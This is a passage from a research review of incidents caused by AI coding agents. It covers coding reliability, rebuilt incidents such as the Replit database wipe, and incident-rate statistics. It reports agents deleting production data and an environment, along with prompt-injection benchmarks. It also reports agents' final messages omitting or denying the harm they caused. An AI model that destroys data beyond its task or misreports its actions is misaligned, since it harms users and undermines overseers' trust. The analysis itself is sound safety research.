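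The validation sets were also too small for the rare categories. Data corruption, for example, occurs in 10 of the 547 failures, so a sample of 69 issues should contain about one case. Near-perfect agreement on such a sample mostly reflects agreement on the common labels.

The two models in the study by Wang and colleagues had a harder task in one respect, because they had no practice session together. Both used the same guide and the same summary of each incident, and they disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, more than half. But somebody else had prepared the summaries, so the check could not reveal facts that a summary omitted or got wrong. Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes, since they are trained on much of the same text.

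Their lowest kappa, 0.65, was for whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm. Kumar and colleagues also had trouble deciding this, with 113 of 487 records (23%) flagged as debatable. The two teams worked with different material and different coders, so the question itself is probably hard. It is also the most important question in the scheme, because the answer determines which events are counted as incidents.

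The repeat labeling of the 72 incidents was not fully independent, because GPT-5.6-luna did it after settling the disagreements between the first two sets of labels. Some of the matches may therefore show only that the model agreed with itself. The author who approved all 30 sampled labels could see them, and people find it easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one unaided. The second reviewer at the Agent Incident Registry could also see the labels under review. That review could still catch omissions and errors, but Kumar and colleagues were right not to turn it into an agreement score.

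### Testing the proposed scheme

A fair test would use coders who did not help write the rules, ideally some who have run cloud systems and some who study language models. Each coder should work alone from the original sources, without seeing anyone else's labels. A random sample would contain few incidents with rare tags, so the organizers should add incidents they expect to have these tags and report the results for those incidents separately.

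The coders should then calculate kappa for each field and tag before they discuss any disagreement. Discussion improves the final labels, but a score calculated afterward measures only how well the coders negotiated. If a rule produces low agreement, they can rewrite it and try it on new incidents, because agreement on the old ones would partly come from memory.

Two coders who enter "unknown" for most incidents can reach a high agreement score without agreeing on any facts. The test should therefore report how often both coders thought the sources settled a question and, in those cases, how often they gave the same answer.

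Even excellent agreement scores would not show that the labels are accurate. Two careful coders who read Crane's post on the day he published it would both have recorded three months of lost data, and both would have been wrong, because Railway later recovered the data. Coders can also agree perfectly on a category that is of little use for prediction, as "wrong target" seems to be. And if the condition identified in a postmortem is wrong, every coder who follows the rules will copy the mistake. Testing whether the condition contributed requires rebuilding the incident without it and seeing whether the agent still does the damage.

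## Testing a reported cause by rebuilding the incident

Blaming the Replit deletion on a shared database implies that development and production used the same database, and that the deletion would have been less likely with separate ones. Replit could confirm the first claim from its own records, but no record can confirm the second, because nobody ran the same session with separate databases. A coder who enters "shared database" as a cause is therefore recording a hypothesis, even when the source is reliable.

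Plausible causes often fail when tested. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, studied teams of agents that had failed to answer questions requiring web research. A language model, GPT-4o (2024), read each log and proposed where an attempt had gone wrong. The researchers then changed the plan or message at that point and reran the attempt from there three times. Of 234 proposed causes, the reruns confirmed 49 and refuted 46. Another 16 changes brought partial progress, and 123 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the changed instruction. A careful person might propose causes more accurately than GPT-4o, but when the researchers reviewed 29 cases that people had labeled, they found 14 of the labels uncertain.

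Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. They want researchers to resume the same agent from the same saved state and change only the suspected factor. Outsiders who study a public incident have no saved state, so Wang and colleagues rebuild the situation from the report.

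### The effect of a hazard

For each incident, ROGUE-AI builds two offline copies of the environment. The *incident condition* contains the hazard that the report blames, and the *matched control* is the same except that it lacks the hazard. Agents receive the same task in both, several times over. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

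The experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves. If they instead compared real incidents with and without a shared database, the two groups might also differ in their tasks, users and models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the estimated effect is about 18 percentage points. There are more control sessions because many replications have a second control, which also removes whatever made the harmful step attractive. Harm is less likely in such a control, but pooling the two types makes little difference here, because the rate would be only 0.3% even if the one harmful session came from the roughly 320 sessions with a matched control.

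The 18 points are an average over 108 replications, which differ greatly. All five models Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none caused harm in 51.

### The rebuilt Replit incident

In the rebuilt case, a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. The system prompt, which the model receives before the task, declares a code freeze. According to the README, preview, testing and production share the database named in `.env`. The test suite recreates the table of executives whenever it runs, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

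A replication has to meet five conditions:

1. *The hazard is reachable.* If no agent could lose the records, a result of zero harm would mean nothing. A scripted agent that acts recklessly must therefore trigger the harm, as it did here.
2. *The harm requires the hazard.* The same reckless script lost no records in the control. A few runs cannot prove that no possible action would, but any harm in the control is subtracted from the effect.
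3. *The two copies differ only in the hazard.* A program compares their files, tools and prompts. If the control also had an easier task, the difference in harm would reflect both changes.
4. *Ordinary work leads to the hazard.* A model from a different company than the builder's walks through the task and looks for steps that nothing motivates. Running the tests after a repair is normal.
5. *The build matches the report.* Each element must come from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps. A build fails if it adds a rule, pressure or a hint.

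The first three conditions make the difference in harm a fair measure of the hazard's effect within the build. The last two determine whether the result applies to the original incident.

The Replit build's main weakness is how closely it matches the report. The original agent ran `npm run db:push`, according to its own messages, but the rebuilt agent destroys the records by running tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the mechanism where a report gives none. Their experiment therefore tests whether a shared database can make routine development work destructive, but it doesn't establish what `db:push` did to Lemkin's data. The README may be another difference, because nobody knows whether the original agent had been told that the database was shared.

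The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats, so the shared database had no measurable effect on it in this build. The other four models must therefore have wiped the records in more than half of their incident sessions.

### Why code decides whether harm occurred

After each session, a program checks the final state of the environment, including files, database rows, sent mail and network logs, and disregards the agent's own account. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 18 of GPT-5.6-luna's 49 harmful sessions and in more than half of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Relying on these messages would have led the researchers to underestimate the harm from both models, especially Gemini.

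A program can still miss harm that it does not look for. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs on printed output, database changes and test result. Ignoring the printed output, 66 matched, and 70 matched on the test result alone. In four runs, the output and test result were the same but the database contents differed. A Replit check that only counted rows would likewise miss a table in which an agent had overwritten every name.

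### Results and the 89% figure

Each of the five models ran three times in every condition. The models caused harm in 18% (GPT-5.6-luna) to 33% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

Wang and colleagues judge a single replication with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect. Three sessions of each kind are too few for one model to meet the threshold. Even if the model caused harm in all three incident sessions and none of the three control sessions, the probability would be exactly 1 in 20, and it must be lower than that. The researchers therefore pool the results from the five models, and they also correct for testing many replications at once.

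| Result | Replications | Included in the 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Supported: significantly more harm than in the controls | 32 | Yes |
| Suggestive: some harm, but no significant difference | 23 | Yes |
| Harm, but no finished control session | 2 | Yes |
| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 | Yes |
| Harm only in later rounds, after revisions to the build | 16 | Yes |
| No harm with any model | 12 | No |

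ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications (96 of 108). A replication counts toward this figure if a single session produces the harm, with no comparison to a control required. In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 replications (53%). The other 51 replications produced no harm in those runs, but 39 of them were added to the total later. Only 32 replications (30%) have statistical support for the reported cause in the main runs.

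The main runs are the right ones for estimating the danger from the tested models. A model of the same age as the original agent may be more informative for judging an old report. But some of the older models were probably much weaker than the agents they replaced. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet, but it might make many mistakes that a stronger agent would avoid.

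Results from the revised builds should be read with more caution. Three builds reproduced the harm once the agent had more turns. In eight others, the builders added a product detail that the report had left out. For example, some chat interfaces load images automatically, which lets an attacker extract data through an image's address. These additions are hard to reconcile with the study's rule that a revision may restore only details the report states. The added details may be accurate, but revising a replication until it produces harm makes it more likely to get a positive result by luck or by adding something the original lacked. The controls received the same changes, which is a useful safeguard. On five of the replications that had failed in the main runs, an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, caused harm in at least half of the incident sessions and in none of 100 control sessions.

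Some of the 32 supported results are also doubtful. For five of them, no control passed the comparison of files, tools and prompts, so part of the effect may come from a difference other than the reported cause. In two, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. At least 25 results have neither problem.

### The hazard-warning experiment

A supported replication does not explain why the agent took the harmful step. To investigate why, Wang and colleagues tested the hazard warnings mentioned earlier and several other changes, one at a time. For each model, they used 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm in at least two of three sessions.

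| Change | Share of sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

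Stating the consequence mattered most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note included only the hazard. So the model often had the relevant fact but did not infer the consequence. In the Replit case, the full warning included the consequence that the tests would drop the production database.

For some models, failing to recognize the danger explains less of the harmful behavior. When the researchers repeated only the harmful step, with a warning directly before it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still took the step in 22 of 49 sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of 49.

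Somebody must already know about the hazard to write the warning, which limits its use as a safeguard. It is most practical for hazards that a tool can detect by itself, such as a test command whose database address matches the production address. The percentages come from replications chosen because the model had repeatedly failed them, so they do not predict how much a warning would help in ordinary use.

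### From a possible cause to the actual one

A replication can show that a hazard produces the harm without establishing that it did so in the original event. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that in a large trial, 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin for her headache and recovered. Because nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it, the trial gives only a range for the probability that the aspirin was responsible, from 60% (1 − 12/30) to 100%.

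We can apply the same formula to the Replit replication. The harm rate was about 50% with the shared database. None of the 15 sessions without it caused harm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. A cautious lower limit is therefore 1 − 20/50, again 60%. But the formula assumes that the original session resembled the tested ones, and Lemkin's agent apparently ran on a different model, had worked on the project for days and used a different command. The model alone can change the answer, because GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records and its sessions therefore provide no evidence that the shared database was responsible.

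Dawid and colleagues also point out that the probabilities for two causes of one event, such as smoking and air pollution for the same cancer, can add up to more than 100%. Evidence that the shared database caused the incident therefore does not count against the broken code freeze as a cause.

Missing system prompts make the resemblance harder to judge. When a report omits the prompt, ROGUE-AI takes one from the product's documentation or uses a generic one. To check whether their own setup affected the results, the researchers also ran ten replications of destructive actions in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission and lost no data, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three sessions in ROGUE-AI's own program, though a single session could be chance. Across all ten replications, each product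 caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same case, where files stored in iCloud had left empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals.

A rebuilt incident may not reproduce the failure if some of the context is missing. In *Rose*, Amaro, Fonseca and Matos (2026) describe a crash in the database software RedisRaft that followed three faults. When they repeated these faults by hand, the crash occurred in 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, 15 runs would have about an 86% chance of producing no crash. Their tool then found that the third fault had to occur while a machine was executing one particular function, and with that timing the crash occurred every time.

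For the same reason, a failed replication of an agent incident is weak evidence. Of the 12 replications that never produced harm, seven involve destructive actions or cloud operations. The reports on those seven describe the harmful command but little of what led the agent to it.

Models also wrote the replications, and another model might have filled in missing details differently. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the agent in both sets. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 incident sessions with the new builds and 11 of 33 with the old, and never in the controls. But the old and new versions gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Chance alone would produce five or six matches if harm recurred for about half of the incidents in each set.

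Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. If the true harm rate is 40%, three sessions will all end without harm about 22% of the time. Even so, the result is a good reason not to draw conclusions about an incident from a single build.

Even if two builds agree, both may differ from the original incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states of a test environment several times, with no language model involved. The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 or 20 of them, depending on how often tools failed. The saved states had omitted the position of a random number generator. Two builders working from the same incomplete report could likewise omit the same detail.

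### How a replication should change the record

A rebuilt incident contains no evidence from the original event. It should never change the grades for the command the agent ran, the data it destroyed or the person who noticed. It can affect only the grade for a cause, and the record should list the result separately, with the models, the number of sessions in each condition, the date and the version of the build. The following rules would suit the coding scheme proposed earlier:

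- *Supported.* Raise the cause by one grade if sources document that the hazard was present, the build meets all five conditions, and a second, independent build gives the same result. The top grade remains reserved for direct records of the original event.
- *Suggestive, or without a control.* Note the result and leave the grade unchanged.
- *Reproduced only by an older or weaker model.* Apply the rule for supported results if that model resembles the original agent and controls confirm the effect. Otherwise, leave the grade unchanged.
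- *Not reproduced.* Leave the grade unchanged unless the build uses the original model, prompt and preceding session. If many runs of such a build show no effect, lower the cause by one grade.

Under these rules, the shared database at Replit keeps its grade. Its presence is well documented and the replication supports its effect, but the rebuilt agent used a different command and no second build has confirmed the result. The old state file at DataTalks.Club also keeps its grade. The deletion did not recur in the rebuilt version, but this does not change the grade because the full session before `terraform destroy` is not public.

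The date matters because newer models may avoid mistakes that older ones made. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 63 replications that remained after a safety filter blocked 30 and a setup error excluded 15. Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63 replications. Such an improvement should not lower the grade of a cause in an old incident, because a different model did the damage.

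## Comparing incident counts across agents, vendors and years

A company choosing between two coding agents might compare how many published incidents each has. Those numbers reflect how dangerous the agents are, but also how much people use them and how often users report a failure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw counts mix these three factors. Multiplying them gives the number of reports to expect:

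expected reports = exposure × incident rate × chance that an incident is reported

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of sessions. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure.

### When the worse agent has fewer reports

In this invented example, most of agent A's users work at companies that handle failures internally, while most of agent B's users are hobbyists who post about them.

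| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 50 | 10 |
| Incidents | 200 | 50 |
| Chance of a report | 5% | 40% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 20 |
| Expected reports per million sessions | 2.5 | 4 |

Agent A causes four times as many incidents as agent B but has half as many reports. A still looks safer after dividing by sessions, with 2.5 reports per million sessions against B's 4. An analyst who knows the number of sessions but not how likely incidents are to be reported can still calculate a threshold. A has more incidents per session than B if its incidents are less than 62.5% as likely to be reported (2.5 / 4). Readers can then judge whether such a difference in reporting is plausible.

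Wang and colleagues cataloged 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's, 22 involving Google's and 17 involving Cursor. They think these numbers probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations, so a company can move up the list by testing its models and publishing the failures. An incident counts once for every vendor involved. For example, a deletion by Claude inside Cursor adds one to both Anthropic's and Cursor's totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, reports that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

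Self-driving cars allow a rare check of news-based counts. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total miles every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation either.

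The mismatch arises partly because the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas under human supervision. Chance also has a large effect, because the database has at most four incidents in any month. Even so, anyone who had used the news-based series to follow collisions in California would have learned very little. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles declined. That decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

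### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Every record needed a retrievable source and a quotation that established the event. They set aside 52 leads that lacked such a source.

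*Realized harm*, meaning a consequence for a real party, occurred in 184 records (38%). The rest describe demonstrations or attempts. The share with realized harm varies by causal role, from zero when someone only elicited a response to 33% when the agent acted, 42% when an AI system was the target, and 86% when a person acted on AI output. It varies even more with how the event became public.

| Disclosure class | Records | Realized harm |
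|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure: a flaw or threat in a released product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The overall 38% share therefore depends mainly on how many records of each class the registry contains. For their main result, Kumar and colleagues kept only the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as the agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

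One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31% (81 of 261). Excluding the ten largest source sites raises it to 40% (67 of 166). If the research site had published another 75 demonstrations, the share would have dropped to 20% even though the agents were no safer.

The 24% and 40% figures are shares of published records. They don't estimate risk, because the registry has no data on sessions that ended without an incident. Kumar and colleagues use the 40% only to show how strongly the result depends on a few publishers. It is not a corrected version of the 24%, since removing the largest sites produces another selection with its own biases.

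Harm also seems to rise with autonomy in the registry. Among the 336 records, harm was realized in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. The last column of the table gives the number of records from events in the wild or safety failures, the two classes in which harm is usually realized.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | Realized harm | In the wild or safety failure |
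|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval needed for major steps | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

The last two columns rise together. Within the two classes where harm is usually real, the share with realized harm shows no clear trend: 6 of 7, 2 of 2, 40 of 52 and 30 of 33. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure classes. The recalculated shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which no longer rise steadily.

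This adjustment does not prove that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents cause more accidents, they will also produce more records in the safety failure class, and holding the mix of classes constant would remove part of the real effect of autonomy. The registry data fit both this explanation and the possibility that researchers prefer to demonstrate attacks on assistants. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how much people used each type of system, or compare systems that differ only in autonomy.

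### What could measure exposure

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, so the right unit depends on the harm. They suggest starting with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" For database deletions, the question might be "Among coding sessions in which the agent can alter a production database, in how many per quarter does the agent delete production data without authorization?"

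| Unit | Who could supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | The company that makes the agent | Sessions differ greatly in length and supervision |
| Commands or tool calls | The agent's maker or the model's developer | Most commands cannot destroy anything |
| Write-enabled hours: time in which the agent can alter production | The customer, with help from the hosting company | Requires knowing every credential within the agent's reach |

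The companies hold most of these data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions. It covers whole sessions in Claude Code but only single tool calls from customers' own agents, because the researchers could not reliably link those agents' requests into sessions. Even within one company, incidents per session for one product cannot be compared with incidents per tool call for another.

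What a session involves also varies with the user's experience and over time. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If long, unsupervised turns cause most deletions, the risk of deletion per session could grow even while the typical session stayed the same.

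The incident rate per command depends heavily on how many harmless commands an agent runs. In a sample of almost a million tool calls from customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that runs twice as many harmless commands per task would have about half the incident rate without being any safer. Counting only commands that delete or overwrite data would be better, but avoiding unnecessary deletions would then not improve an agent's rate.

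Write-enabled hours come closest to measuring the opportunity for a production deletion. They would have included the time when the PocketOS agent could find and use a token for the live volume, even though its task was in staging. Neither the agent's maker nor the hosting company could calculate this figure alone, because the maker may not know which database is live, and the hosting company may not be able to tell an agent's request from its owner's if both use the same token.

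Calculating an incident rate requires the total number of sessions, which a published sample does not provide. A later analysis by Anthropic covers a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. Dividing all known Claude Code incidents by 400,000 would greatly overstate the rate, because those incidents come from all sessions. A sample can only give a rate if the incidents and sessions come from the same group of users. *SWE-chat* (2026) meets this condition and does not depend on a vendor. It contains full sessions from hundreds of people using eight coding agents, but its users are unlikely to be typical, and serious incidents will be rare in a collection of that size.

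Comparing how often two agents cause rare incidents takes a large number of sessions. Suppose one agent causes twice as many incidents per session as another, and researchers observe the same number of sessions for each. By a rough calculation, they need about 68 incidents in total, around 23 of them from the safer agent, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, damage that was hard to reverse occurred about once in 1,900 sessions. If the safer agent had that rate, the researchers would need about 43,000 sessions of each agent, more than twice as many as Tang and colleagues had for all agents combined. If the safer agent destroyed a production database once in a million sessions, they would need about 23 million sessions of each. Research on self-driving cars faces the same difficulty, and *When Compliance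 Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that demonstrating safety differences takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Comparisons that need no exposure data

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure mechanism exists, no matter how many sessions ended safely, so researchers can use a registry to look for mechanisms that a benchmark leaves out.

InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, which combine 17 tools that a user might have with 62 attacks. Each case hides a prompt injection in the text that a tool returns. Kumar and colleagues matched the tools to the 12 types of system in their registry. Enterprise assistants and browser agents each correspond to 434 cases and coding agents to 186, while the other nine types have none. This matching is an analogy, because InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic agent program.

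The more important gap is that InjecAgent includes no accidents that happen without an attacker. In the registry, the agent acted in 82 of the 92 safety failures, and 77 of those caused real harm, for example when the agent ran destructive shell commands or published something nobody had asked it to publish. To cover such accidents, a benchmark would have to vary the task, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the options for recovery, without any malicious text. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so the gap matters only if someone treats a good score as evidence of general safety.

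The audit does not depend on how common each mechanism is, but it can't determine how many tests each one should get. It is harder to draw a conclusion when a benchmark tests a mechanism that the registry lacks, because the mechanism may be rare or victims may never have noticed it.

Researchers can also compare models without exposure data by testing them on replications of the same incidents, but the ranking can depend on which incidents they choose. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly equal overall harm rates, 18% and 19%. In replications without an attacker, the rates were 20% and 26%, but in those with untrusted instructions, they were 7% and 0%. Differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm rates, far less than differences between replications did. If researchers tested each model on a different set of incidents,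 they would mostly be measuring differences between the sets.

### Estimating incidents that no catalog contains

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. Researchers can apply this method, called *capture-recapture*, to two incident catalogs. Suppose one catalog has 90 incidents, another has 60, and 30 appear in both. Half of the second catalog's incidents are then also in the first. If the second catalog is a fair sample of all incidents, the first must contain about half of them, which suggests a total of

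90 × 60 / 30 = 180

The two catalogs together contain 120 different incidents, so about 60 are missing from both.

The estimate assumes that an incident's presence in one catalog does not affect its chance of being in the other. Catalogs that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose 600 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 180 of them. If one catalog lists half of the covered incidents (90) and the other independently lists a third (60), they would share about 30, and the formula would give 180. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it would be the same whether newspapers had missed 420 incidents or 10,000.

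The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both compile news reports, so their overlap has this problem. The 115 duplicates in the Agent Incident Registry cannot be used for an estimate either. Kumar and colleagues point out that their source types overlap and that they did not sample them at random, so the duplicates provide no information about events that nobody disclosed.

Severity can also make the estimate too low. If serious incidents are more likely to be in both catalogs, the overlap is larger than chance would produce. Talluri and colleagues found that companies' and users' lists of cloud failures agreed mainly on the major ones. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If coders fail to recognize 10 of the 30 shared incidents because the reports describe them differently, the estimate rises to 270.

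Medical researchers have used the method to correct a comparison between two groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines cases of the nerve disease ALS among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 among those deployed to the war and 0.38 among the others. Adding an estimate of the missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to about 1.7. Uneven reporting between two agents' users could similarly distort the ratio of the agents' incident counts.

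Better estimates for agents would need sources that collect incidents in different ways, such as users' complaints and a hosting company's records of emergency restorations. These sources are not fully independent, because a user who asks the company for help may also post a complaint. With three or more sources, researchers can model some of this dependence. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems and estimates the number of missed incidents separately for each period or region. A study of agents could make separate estimates for severe and minor losses. Such models can count incidents that had no chance of entering any source only if researchers make an assumption about how many there are.

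### Comparing years and model versions

Wang and colleagues' catalog has 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, but use of coding agents was also growing quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If reports of Codex incidents had tripled in that time, reports per user would have fallen by more than 40%. The share of users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours also rose nearly tenfold. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that use by OpenAI's own researchers, measured at customer prices, grew even faster.

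*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that use of AI as a whole is rising much faster than incidents. It relies on only three yearly data points, its incident index mixes near misses with real harm, and its usage index depends mostly on consumer products. The conclusion is plausible for AI in general but is weak evidence about coding agents.

A reporting bias distorts comparisons over time less if it stays constant. If an incident is equally likely to be reported in both years, the proportional change in reports per unit of exposure equals the proportional change in the incident rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this kind of stability in a case study of chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations seeking support on the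 subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore increased, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and after making rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

Coding agents are a harder case because use, products and reporting can all change within months. The following rules would make comparisons more reliable:

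- Date each incident by when it happened, and allow every year the same time for reports to arrive. In the self-driving data of Abraham and colleagues, the average delay was 170 days, so the latest months always look too safe. A study could count only incidents reported within a year of the event.
- Use the same searches and inclusion rules for every year. If researchers add a source in 2026, they should search it for 2025 as well.
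- Divide by a measure of exposure that fits the harm, and report changes in what one unit contains, such as session length or the share of sessions without approvals.
- State how much reporting would have to change to reverse the result. If reports double while exposure triples, the incident rate falls by a third with constant reporting, but it rises if the chance of a report drops by more than a third.
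- Assign an incident to a model version only if a source names it. The release date is a poor guide, because users can keep an older model or choose a cheaper one, as Lemkin apparently did at Replit.
- Separate the model from the product. If a vendor releases a new model and makes deletions require approval in the same week, a drop in incidents could come from either change. The vendor could give both versions to randomly chosen users during the same weeks, with the same permissions. Outsiders can run both versions on the same rebuilt incidents.
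- Publish no trend if the data cannot support one. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100. For write-enabled hours, abstaining will often be the right choice until companies release better data.

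## Reporting incentives and disclosure rules

Comparing agents by incident counts is misleading when people report a larger share of one agent's failures than another's. Whether people report a failure, and which cause they name, depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose. A company can lose customers, an engineer can lose a job, and a newspaper can gain readers. An account from someone with such an interest may still be true, but the person classifying the incident can use that interest to decide which parts to check first.

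### What each party gains and loses

A company that makes a coding agent loses sales if customers believe the agent deletes data, so it has little reason to publicize a deletion that only one customer knows about. Once the customer has gone public, a fast reply with a list of repairs probably hurts sales less than silence, and Replit's chief executive responded that way. If the company has to name a cause, blaming the customer's permissions or missing backups hurts sales least. Makers of the surrounding tools can discuss an agent's mistakes more freely. Railway and Prisma both wrote about deletions by agents in articles that promoted their own safeguards.

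A company that runs an agent on its own systems can often stay silent about a failure without consequences if it restores the data before customers notice. But for a small company that depends on someone else's platform, a public complaint may be the best way to get help. When Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion, Railway had not yet recovered his data. The need for help may be one reason founders of small companies feature in so many of the well-known cases.

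An employee who let an agent delete a production database has much to lose by publishing the story and may be under a duty of confidentiality. An Amazon engineer in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) asked for anonymity even to describe colleagues who no longer reviewed code. Grigorev, who owned the platform he lost, could publish what he liked, and he told Nolan that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. Owners who take the blame bias the record toward user error, while an employee explaining the same deletion to a manager has an incentive to blame the agent rather than admit to giving it an administrator account.

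Security researchers earn credit, and sometimes a bounty, for finding a new flaw in a named product. They earn nothing comparable for documenting an accident in which every component worked as designed, which may partly explain why demonstrated attacks outnumber accidents in the catalogs. Security vendors benefit from any incident that makes customers want protection, especially if their product addresses the cause.

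Internal failures often become public only through journalists, because journalists can protect anonymous sources. But journalists also compete for readers, and a story about a rogue agent attracts more of them than one about a failed backup. Two stories from 2026 show both effects.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region. On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

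In a reply headed as a correction, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that no customer asked about it. Reuters adds that the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted or whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

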